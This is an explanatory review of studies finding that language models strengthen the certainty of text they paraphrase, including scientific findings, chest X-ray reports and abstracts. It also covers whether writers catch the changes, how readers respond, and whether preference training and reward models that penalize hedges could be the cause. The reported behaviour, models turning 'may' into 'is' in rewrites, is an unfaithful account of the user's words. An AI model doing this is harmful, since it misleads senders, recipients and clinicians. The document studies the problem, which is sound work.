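In the scientific tasks, the two runs conflicted for between 7% and 18% of pairs, depending on the model and task. Belem and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to judge these pairs. It rated half of them as ties, and its answers for another third also changed with the order. It found that certainty decreased in 11.3% of the conflicting pairs and increased in 4.2%, so treating all of them as ties misses a few cases in which a model made a text less certain.

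### Checking the judge against people

The researchers also had 129 American adults with university degrees compare 240 of the pairs. Each person judged 20 pairs, or about 11 judgments per pair.

These participants often disagreed, even though they had passed a screening test that required them to match the majority's answer on at least four of five examples. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. Other studies of certainty have found similarly low agreement.

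People disagreed too much for there to be a single right answer, so the researchers compared the judge with the average opinion. They used Kendall's tau-b, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. The judge's correlation with the human consensus was 0.47, while an individual's correlation with the consensus of the other people averaged 0.34. GPT-5.4 mini is therefore a better guide to the average reader than a randomly chosen person would be, though it is less reliable for predicting what any particular reader will think.

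A judge can also rank pairs well and still report changes too readily. An earlier test, with a slightly different prompt, gives some idea of how often this happens. The researchers built 100 pairs meant to decrease in certainty, 100 meant to increase and 100 meant to stay the same. The judge recognized 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases, but it also marked nine of the equal pairs as increases and four as decreases. For another 25 equal pairs, its answers were inconsistent when the order of the texts was switched. Some of the 13 pairs marked as changed may really differ in certainty, since three of the researchers rated a sample of the equal pairs and also agreed poorly about them.

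### What the models had to rewrite

The scientific texts were 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED, a dataset that matches research findings with news reports about them. The medical texts were 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports written at a Boston hospital. The researchers chose half of these sentences for their tentative wording and half for their certainty, so hedges were much more common than in a typical report.

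Each model paraphrased the scientific findings and the X-ray sentences. It also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist would and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that were either more or less certain than the source.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
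| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The figures for news-style rewrites are the most striking but the least relevant to a user who wants a message polished, because asking for newspaper style means asking for more than a paraphrase. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can help an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept those words, but Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered".

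Paraphrasing is closer to what the user wants, and when the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of between 37.5% and 64% of them. The rates for radiology are much lower, which may be partly because the prompts differed. The prompt for scientific findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that can't reuse "may be more important" has to find an equally tentative phrase, which is hard even for a careful writer. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the one for simplifying them told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

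### More often up than down

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2.0 times as often as they lowered it. In one paraphrase, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed a claim that happiness at having a child "may be strongest" the first time to say that it "is strongest". Another source sentence concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in elderly women with diabetes. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this expected benefit to an observed one by writing that the treatment had "significantly reduced" the fat.

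Two models were exceptions. On the scientific tasks, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often, with ratios of 0.9 and 1.0 respectively. On the radiology tasks, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it, with a ratio of 0.6.

The tilt is also weaker in plain paraphrasing than in news writing. Averaged over the five models, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 50.6% of the scientific findings and raised it in 26.7%, which leaves 23.9% in which it fell. In the news task, the models raised certainty in 39.7% of cases and lowered it in 24.6%. (The paper gives an average ratio of 1.4 for paraphrasing, although the average rates give only 1.1. It probably averages the five models' separate ratios.)

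Models also often make a text less certain. For example, one model began its paraphrase with "The results suggest", although in the source sentence higher crop yields were "shown to be more effective" in reducing land use when accompanied by other measures.

### Tentative sources

An overall rate combines tentative and confident sentences, even though those that are already very tentative or very confident can hardly become more so. To separate tentative sentences from confident ones, Belem and colleagues had the judge compare the source sentences with one another, then ranked them with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that uses the results of pairwise comparisons to give each text a strength λ. In the simplest version, without ties, the chance that text i beats text j is λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

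A count of tweets sent from Monterrey on the day of an attack ranked near the top, and a sentence in which models "suggest" that farmland "may" help opossums spread ranked near the bottom. The researchers then put 100 scientific findings in a low group and 100 in a high group, leaving 197 in between.

All models except Llama 3.3 raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the findings in the low-certainty group, but lowered it for only 10% to 35% of those in the high-certainty group. In radiology, models raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of the tentative sentences and lowered it for fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Llama 3.3 was again the exception, weakening certain texts at least as often as it strengthened uncertain ones. A pull toward moderate certainty alone would not explain the other models' results, because it should have changed both groups about equally often.

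For someone with a tentative draft, the results for the low group matter more than the overall rates, because a sentence like "I may be able to send the report by Friday" can be made much more certain. Models would strengthen it at least half the time if they treated it like the tentative scientific findings, and about a quarter of the time if they treated it like the tentative X-ray sentences. The study included no everyday messages, so both figures are rough guides at best.

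Some models also strengthened sentences that were already confident. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did this for about 20% of the scientific findings in the high group. One source began "We show that this single meal", and its paraphrase began "Our analysis proves that a single meal". A check for missing hedges alone would not catch this change, because the edit removed no hedge.

### Five paraphrases in a row

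People usually have a message rewritten more than once. A sender may ask for a shorter version and then a friendlier one, and her colleague may have another model condense the message before forwarding it. Belem and colleagues tested a simple form of this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original.

For the scientific findings, increases and decreases in certainty both became much more frequent with the first paraphrase and then leveled off. A second paraphrase of such a text therefore adds little to the distortion.

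More of the X-ray sentences became more certain with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share that had become more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth paraphrases. The share that had become less certain hardly grew, and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

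One chain of paraphrases began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present", and in the end they "are present". Sentences that had become more certain rarely became less certain again, whereas those that had become less certain were more likely to reverse. A model that rewrites a rewrite has no access to the original wording, so nothing prompts it to restore doubt that an earlier rewrite removed.

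This may not happen in every field. The X-ray sentences contain about three times as many epistemic markers per 100 words as the scientific findings, so repeated paraphrasing has more of them to remove, but the two collections differ in other ways too. The chains also used one model and one instruction throughout, unlike a message that passes through several people's software.

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed texts along a chain of 100 rewrites. Human readers then got less accurate information from the texts, but found them more polished and credible.

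### Larger models

Most of the five models in the main comparison are small or inexpensive. To see whether larger models do better, Belem and colleagues tested more GPT, Claude and Gemini models on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. They reported the percentage of rewrites that changed certainty and the percentage that raised it. The difference is the percentage that lowered it.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
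|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

The researchers conclude that larger models tend to distort certainty less, though inconsistently. The pattern in the table differs by company. In news rewriting, the larger Claude models raised certainty less often than the smaller ones, while their rate of lowering it barely changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty about as often as the smaller Gemini model and lowered it less often, so it made fewer changes overall, but a larger share of them were increases.

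GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of the news rewrites, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano did. It raised certainty in only 15.1% and lowered it about twice as often. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, however, it raised certainty nearly six times as often as it lowered it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite, raising certainty more often in news and lowering it more often in radiology. A model's behavior on one kind of text is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat another, and using a larger model does not guarantee that it will preserve hedges.

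### Choosing the most likely words

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. In the main experiments, the models sampled at random from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. This method is common in practice, but a hedge could disappear by chance, and the same request run again might keep it.

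Belem and colleagues repeated the scientific tasks with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, to test whether random sampling caused the changes in certainty. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, with the largest rise for Llama 3.3, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that less random output reduced other kinds of distortion.

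A developer who makes a writing tool more predictable could thus make it inflate certainty more often. Greedy decoding would make the errors easier to reproduce, but a tool that changed a user's "I may be able to" to "I will" would tend to do so again on each retry.

### Whole documents

People also ask models to rewrite whole texts. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase and summarize 500 academic abstracts, all chosen from 2020 because people had almost certainly written them. The models also paraphrased and simplified the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. A rewrite of a long text can merge or omit claims, so the judge had to find the matching claim in each version before comparing their certainty.

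The models changed certainty less often than in single sentences, but more consistently upward. In the academic tasks, they changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims, mostly upward. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, raised it for 21.0% of the claims and lowered it for 1.8%. In the X-ray reports, the models changed only 2% to 5%. Many sentences in such reports are unhedged descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear", which leave little room for an increase.

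For the academic tasks, the paper reports ratios of increases to decreases in certainty between 3.1 and 12.3. The highest is for Llama 3.3, but that model changed certainty in 15.8% of cases and raised it in 12.3%, which gives a ratio of only about 3.5. The reported ratio may be a copying error, since it is the same number as the percentage of increases. The other models' ratios match their rates, so the finding that models raise certainty more often than they lower it doesn't depend on this figure.

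These results are less well supported than those for single sentences. The researchers checked the judge on a set of radiology rewrites for which they had chosen the direction of the change, but they had also used that set to improve the judge's prompt. They had no comparable set for the abstracts, and they describe the document results as initial evidence.

### Slight changes and false alarms

The judge considered most of the changes slight. Belem and colleagues found that between 44.3% and 75.3% of rewrites in the news task changed the text's certainty, but the judge rated only between 4.3% and 15.6% as clearly more or less certain. Among these clear changes, four of the five models still made more increases than decreases, with ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

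A slight difference on this scale can still matter. One source sentence said that a strong social media presence "may be more important" for a fashion model than a contract with a top agency, and the rewrite said that it "can matter more". The judge scored the difference 1.5, halfway between slight and clear. The edit is similar to changing "I may be able to" to "I can", which a reader can take as a yes. But the examples of inflation also include a change from "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate", which would be unlikely to change anyone's plans. Neither the broad count nor the strict one measures how many of the changes would alter what a reader is entitled to expect.

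The judge's false alarms also affect the low rates more than the high ones. If it detects 95% of real changes and flags 13% of unchanged pairs, as in the test with constructed pairs, a measured rate of 75.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 76%, and one of 37.5% to about 30%. False alarms alone could produce the 12.5% measured for GPT-5.4 nano on simplified X-ray sentences. This correction is rough because the error rates come from 100 pairs of each kind, all about science, and from a different version of the prompt. The constructed changes were also probably easier to spot than real ones.

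### A second evaluator

Another risk of relying on one judge is that GPT-5.4 mini might favor rewrites by models in its own family. To check this, the researchers repeated the sentence-level evaluation with one of the classifiers they had rejected as the main measure. This classifier was trained on human ratings of scientific findings and scored each text separately.

The classifier detected fewer changes than the judge did, in between 24.7% and 36.0% of scientific paraphrases and between 6.0% and 13.0% of X-ray paraphrases by the original five models. It also found low rates for the GPT models in news rewriting, so favoritism by the judge probably doesn't explain those rates. The classifier is poor at detecting increases in certainty when the original text is already confident, so its lower totals don't show that the judge's were wrong.

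The two methods work very differently, but their results mostly agree that increases in certainty are more common than decreases, which is better evidence than either method would provide alone. Their results differ for Llama 3.3. According to the classifier, it raised certainty more often than it lowered it in all four tasks. In X-ray paraphrases, for instance, it raised certainty in 11.8% of cases and lowered it in 1.2%. Whether Llama is the main exception may therefore depend on the method used. GPT-5.4 nano seems to be an exception under both methods, at least for scientific paraphrases, where the classifier also found slightly more decreases than increases.

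### Newer models and other evidence

All of the texts were in English and came from only two fields. Hedging conventions vary between languages, so the rates could be quite different for a message in Japanese or Spanish.

Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. A revised version of the paper still covers only those models. Results changed unevenly from smaller models to larger ones, so the rates for newer models can't be assumed to be higher or lower.

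No replication on newer models seems to exist yet. The closest independent work is *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models preserve diagnostic uncertainty when they transform clinical text. It covers Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. It first measures whether the model kept each clinical claim, then whether the claims it kept have the same level of uncertainty as before. A separate measure covers added hedging. Unlike a general comparison of how certain two texts sound, this design can distinguish a model that leaves out a possible diagnosis from one that reports it as definite, and those errors could lead a doctor to very different decisions.

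*SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive verbs such as "prove" and "demonstrate" stayed at about 9.3. This is consistent with models mostly deleting hedges without adding boosters. But the study did not compare drafts with their rewrites, so changes in the field's topics or in authors' habits could account for some of the decline.

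## Whether writers notice, and how recipients read the result

In the paraphrasing experiments, no person read the models' output before the judge scored it. Someone who asks a model to polish a message usually reads the result before sending it, and can change "I will" back to "I may be able to". If senders reliably caught and corrected these changes, certainty inflation would take a little of their time but never reach the recipient.

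The best evidence on whether writers notice the added certainty comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*. They had people correct a model's text until it reflected their own opinion, then asked strangers how the writer came across in the text.

### How the experiment worked

The writers in the main study were 1,501 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100, for example, that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for everyone eligible. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

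A model then received only one of these (the rating, the reasons or the paragraph) and wrote a paragraph of its own. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in June 2025. The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, then say which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain it to someone.

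Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, from how clear the text was to how much its writer probably earned. About ten people rated each paragraph, and the researchers didn't tell them that some of the texts came from a model. The main analysis leaves out the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since they would probably not have sent the model's version.

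### How certain the writers seemed

With a model's help, writers seemed an average of 7.4 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also seemed 4.3 points more extreme in their opinions and 0.7 points less open to changing their minds, though few readers would notice a difference that small. All three models shifted nearly every attribute in the same direction.

The confidence ratings also became more alike, with their standard deviation falling from 24.1 points for the writers' own paragraphs to 20.5 for the AI-assisted ones. Because the average rose while the spread shrank, low ratings probably rose more than high ones. That would fit the paraphrasing results, in which most models strengthened tentative findings more often than they weakened confident ones. If so, 7.4 points may understate the change for a writer who hedges a lot.

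For someone who wants a finished draft polished, though, the average may be too high, because it includes cases in which the model saw only a number and had to invent the reasons. Röttger and colleagues report how much the models changed readers' impressions, averaged over the 20 attributes with a 100-point scale:

| What the model received | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | 10.2 |
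| A list of reasons | 9.8 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 5.9 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.5 |

A full draft roughly halved the distortion. These averages combine measures ranging from relevance to anger, so the change in confidence alone may have been larger or smaller.

Readers' ratings also can't show which words made the difference. Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.0 points clearer and 22.7 points more informative, and a clear, well-informed writer may seem confident even with every "perhaps" left in. Part of the 7.4-point difference could come from better prose rather than lost hedges.

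Röttger and colleagues tested whether the models had simply revealed confidence that the writers had but expressed badly. They compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, including one about their confidence. AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate.

### How much the writers changed

Writers edited only 23% of the models' paragraphs, even though they were instructed to continue until the text reflected their opinion. Most edits were small, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the original and edited versions, where 1 means identical.

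Even a small edit can matter, such as putting back "may". But the researchers found that the texts distorted readers' impressions about as much with the writers' edits as without them, which suggests that writers were not using the edits to restore their own level of certainty.

The writers preferred the models' paragraphs to their own in 63% of cases and had no preference in about 21%. Laziness can't easily explain this, because they had already written a paragraph themselves. When Röttger and colleagues asked those who preferred the model's version why, 52% said it reflected their opinion better.

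These writers were paid volunteers giving opinions to strangers, and nobody would later hold them to what they said. The researchers acknowledge that people may check more carefully when their job or reputation is at stake.

### Warning the writers

Perhaps the writers didn't know that a model might change how they came across. In a follow-up study with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues showed everyone except a control group a pop-up warning, which they had to acknowledge before editing the model's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One group read about two effects that most writers dislike, including AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. Another read about two that writers welcome, greater clarity and relevance. A third read about all four.

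Writers in the control group edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the model's version in 57.8% of cases. None of the warned groups differed significantly on either measure, so the researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept these texts.

That conclusion is fair for ignorance of the general risk, but a writer can know that models tend to exaggerate and still miss it in a particular paragraph. The pop-ups didn't point to specific sentences or mention confidence. The experiment didn't test anything like "Your draft said 'may be able to' and this version says 'will'", which would give the user a specific change to accept or undo. With only about 160 writers in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

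General warnings have also failed with biased autocomplete. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an autocomplete tool that favored one side. In a survey afterwards, those who used the tool had moved toward the side it favored. Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views, and that warning people before and after the task did not reduce the effect.

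### Reviewing AI drafts at work

Everyday email is closer to the message about Friday, but there is less evidence about it. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), people answered emails on a phone with AI suggestions, accepting about nine per email. They made 30% of their replies entirely from suggestions and edited nothing afterwards, but they still felt in control of what the emails said. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) report in *Reactive Writers* that people who wrote with AI didn't notice its influence and also felt fully in control, because they could always edit the text. Being able to edit a text evidently reassures people even when they don't edit it.

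PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

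In real clinics, doctors and nurses have been much choosier. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes three pilots in which staff used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these pilots, they used 2.6% with little or no editing. In another trial, physicians kept the pleasantries from the drafts but made substantive changes to the rest.

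These results don't necessarily conflict. A busy doctor can ignore a draft that is useless from the first line, but Biro and colleagues hid single mistakes in replies that otherwise looked usable. Certainty inflation is much more like those hidden mistakes, and may be even harder to spot, because the user recognizes her own topic, date and reasons in the rewrite and so has less reason to check it than a doctor reading a reply that a model wrote from scratch.

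Still, some professionals do correct a model's certainty. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 medical notes that AI systems had drafted from recorded consultations and clinicians had then revised. Of 713 edited passages, 29 (4.1%) included a change in certainty, such as from "due to" to "likely due to". Some changes made the text more certain and others less certain. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't count the mistakes that remained, so the 4.1% could mean that the drafts rarely got the certainty wrong or that clinicians rarely noticed.

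### What readers do with the result

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether AI assistance makes writers seem so much more confident that recipients act differently. They reused paragraphs from the main study, selecting the 200 pairs in which the model had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

In the first experiment, 802 readers played a trust game for real money. In each of four rounds, a reader saw a paragraph, received 20 pence, and decided how much to give the writer. The researchers said that the writer would get three times whatever the reader gave and could return some of it. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average than unassisted ones. The difference was 0.58 pence where the model had changed readers' impressions least and 2.49 pence, about an eighth of the money available, where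 it had changed them most.

The other experiment measured persuasion. Almost 8,000 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than the human-written ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points when distortion was high and not significant when it was low.

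The experiments don't isolate certainty, so they don't show that sounding surer makes people trust a writer more. The researchers selected pairs by the average change over 20 attributes, and the largest reported change was in how informative the text seemed. Some of the pairs with the most distortion may have started with a weak paragraph that the model greatly improved. In the trust game, the writers never made a decision, because every reader got back one and a half times what they had given. The game therefore shows that readers trusted these writers more, but it didn't test whether the writers deserved that trust.

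Atlassian, a workplace software company, ran an experiment on something closer to commitment: how finished a document seems. It had 903 office workers review a proposal for reducing IT support requests. The proposal had two planted flaws, including the lack of a plan for getting employees to use the new help site. Reviewers of an AI-polished version were 22% less likely to point out that flaw than reviewers of the rough version, and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finalized. When the polished version was labeled "Early Draft", the share who considered it highly finalized fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers were as willing to criticize it as the rough version. The label worked much like a hedge, by signaling that the text wasn't settled. These results deserve some caution because Atlassian did the research itself and used a language model to classify the written answers.

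Recipients may react differently if they know a message was written with AI. SciTechDaily reports on a survey by Cardon and Coman (2025), in which about 1,100 professionals judged congratulatory emails after learning how much AI had contributed. When a supervisor had used a lot of AI, 40% to 52% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 83% when the supervisor had used little. A colleague who suspects that a model wrote "I will" might discount it in the same way. The readers in the trust game had no such warning, and recipients of ordinary emails usually don't either.

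In the largest test with real email, *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees at six companies sent work emails that they wrote alone or that GPT-5 rewrote in a playful or professional tone. Over 16,880 emails, neither kind of rewriting directly changed how often recipients opened or answered a message, or how fast they replied. Emails that were more positive did get more replies. The paper doesn't report what recipients believed or planned, and someone who takes "I will" as a firm commitment and cancels a backup plan may reply just as quickly as someone who keeps the plan.

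### Does approval amount to adoption?

A sender who reads "I will send the report by Friday" and sends it unchanged has approved the sentence. It is harder to determine whether she now means it as firmly as it is worded.

There is a good case that a writer who accepts a model's firmer version of her message is still expressing her own view. People have long signed letters that assistants drafted, and nobody thinks those letters express only the assistant's views. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers could compare the model's paragraph with their own, and about a third of the time they both preferred the model's and said that it reflected their opinion better. A hesitant writer may read a firm version of her thought and realize that it is what she meant. She may also have wanted to sound surer. The writers in the study generally welcomed seeming more confident, so those whom the models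 made sound more certain might well not object.

The writers did object to other changes. They rated their willingness to let AI make their political stance seem more extreme at an average of 35 out of 100, where 50 is neutral. Seeming less open to other views was also among the changes they were least willing to accept. Yet they approved paragraphs that had both effects, so their approval can't have meant they endorsed everything the text conveyed. It's also hard to accept seeming more confident while refusing to seem more extreme, or the reverse, since readers who thought a writer more extreme tended to think the writer more confident too (a correlation of 0.60).

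The writers also chose between two whole paragraphs, and someone may prefer the clearer one even if one of its sentences sounds too certain. Their choice is therefore weak evidence that they accepted any particular word. Better evidence would be that a writer saw the change in certainty and kept it, but the experiment didn't record that.

These results are also harder to apply to the message about Friday because it makes a commitment rather than stating an opinion. A writer who sounds too sure about vaccination can become surer, and the autocomplete experiments suggest that some people's views do move toward what a model has helped them write. But if she sounds too sure of delivering a report, agreeing with the sentence won't get her the missing sales figures. If she wrote "I might" only because she hadn't made up her mind, she could decide by approving "I will", provided that she notices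 the change.

Writers who like to seem confident about politics may not want to seem confident about a deadline. Röttger and colleagues asked how writers came across to readers, but not what readers thought the writers were obliged to do.

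## Why models may strengthen what they rewrite

Most writers in those experiments left the model's wording alone, so it would help if models didn't add certainty in the first place. How to prevent that depends on the cause. Random word choice can't be the whole explanation, because Belem and colleagues found more inflation when the models always picked the most likely next token. They discuss several other explanations, more than one of which could be true, but their experiments don't identify the mechanism.

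### The model's view of the claim

People sometimes drop a hedge because they think the claim is true. An editor who is sure that a drug works might shorten "the drug may help" to "the drug helps" without noticing. If models did the same, they would strengthen claims they rate as likely true and weaken those they rate as unlikely.

Belem and colleagues tested this explanation with the scientific findings. They asked models about each claim and combined the stance and certainty of each answer into a score for how strongly the model supported or opposed the claim. They compared these scores with the direction and size of the changes in the rewrites. If the explanation were right, the correlation would be clearly positive, but it was about −0.1 (Kendall's tau-b).

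The test relies on the views models state when asked, which may differ from whatever influences their wording. But the X-ray results also count against belief as the main cause. A model can't determine whether a particular patient has fluid around the lungs, yet the models strengthened many of the tentative X-ray sentences.

Models may also replace a source's wording with phrases they have often seen. Belem and colleagues suggest this may be why the models changed the scientific findings more often than the X-ray sentences. A general claim about vitamin D may resemble more sentences in the training data than an observation about one patient's lungs does. But the two sets of prompts also differed, so the gap is weak evidence for this idea.

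### Shortening

Hedges are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them. If inflation is a side effect of shortening, it should be common in rewrites shorter than their source and rare in those of equal length.

Belem and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It accounted for the change in length, how similar the two texts were in meaning, and which model wrote the output. Shorter rewrites were more likely to be inflated (coefficient −0.96, negative because inflation falls as length rises). Asking for news style still increased inflation after these adjustments (coefficient 0.74). Both effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

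Even when only rewrites within one word of the source's length were counted, several models raised the certainty in about 45% to 55% of their news rewrites. The direction of the changes varied a good deal across the other models and tasks.

Shortening therefore seems to be one cause among others. But the evidence for other causes comes mainly from news rewriting and is less clear for plain paraphrasing, which is closer to polishing a message. The matched-length analysis rules out heavy compression as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out deleted hedges. Its one-word allowance is enough to turn "may increase" into "increases", and a model can also delete a hedge and use the saved word elsewhere.

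Some edits make the writer sound more committed without cutting any words. "I might send the report by Friday" and "I will send the report by Friday" have the same number of words, so a user who tells the model not to shorten her message could still find the first changed to the second.

### Habits learned from science news

People exaggerated research long before language models existed. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. For studies that found only a correlation, they rated how strongly each text claimed a cause. Their scale rose from "might increase cancer risk" through "can increase" to "increases", similar to the steps by which a model removes doubt.

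A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, which scientists approve, before journalists wrote anything.

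The exaggeration didn't clearly win the universities more news coverage. The share of press releases covered by at least one news outlet was 57% for those with inflated causal claims and 50% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Releases that included a caveat about cause may even have done slightly better. The study was observational, so it can't show whether exaggerating a release changed its coverage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that these overstatements later became less common, but a model trained on many years of text could still pick up the older habit.

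Belem and colleagues had their model judge check whether news versions of scientific findings changed the certainty of the originals. It found a change in 44.3% to 75.3% of the versions written by models, compared with 23.9% of those people had written from the same kind of findings. If models simply imitated science journalists, these rates should be similar.

This is not a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole articles for an editor, not rewriting a single sentence on request, and may have known things about the research that the sentence didn't mention. The selection of texts probably also lowered the human rate. The researchers used only findings whose news version human raters had scored at least 4 out of 5 for matching content, which would tend to exclude the loosest human versions. The models' rewrites weren't filtered this way. A fair test would give journalists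 and models the same sentences and instructions.

Imitating news can't explain why models also inflate certainty in plain paraphrases. Belem and colleagues therefore consider a broader explanation, that models learn how certain each kind of text usually sounds and write that way however certain the source is. Radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt, which might explain why models changed X-ray reports less. But hedging is also normal in academic prose, and the models still mostly raised the certainty of abstracts when told to preserve the academic tone.

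### Preference training

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and after that on comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing responses tend to reject hedged ones, the language model could learn to avoid hedges on any topic.

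Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in models from 2023 and earlier. When asked to express certainty, the base and fine-tuned models in the GPT-3 family produced more hedges than boosters, but the version trained with RLHF did the opposite. The researchers also used a public reward model to score differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers averaged 4.03, those with boosters 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86.

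The human choices used to train that reward model were much less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters, such as "definitely" and "clearly", were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters apparently had a mild dislike of hedges but no preference for boosters.

A model trained on such preferences should produce plainer statements, deleting "may" from tentative sentences and "clearly" from emphatic ones. The frequent strengthening of tentative findings fits that prediction. Preference training explains less well why two of the models also strengthened some findings that were already confident, or why GPT-5.4 nano, which has presumably had preference training too, showed no overall tendency to strengthen scientific findings. Companies' training methods differ, so preference training might cause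 inflation in some models and not in others.

Newer reward models still penalize hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and the one that led a public ranking. They compared answers such as "The answer is 12" with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy in picking the correct one fell by an average of 22.6%.

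Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, then removed it before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions they got right and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. This suggests much of the bias was a fairly simple reaction to the wording.

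Both studies used questions and answers, where a small penalty is reasonable when a model hedges a fact it knows. In a rewrite, the hedge is part of the user's message, so penalizing it is a mistake. Neither study tested whether reward models penalize such hedges when they can see the user's draft.

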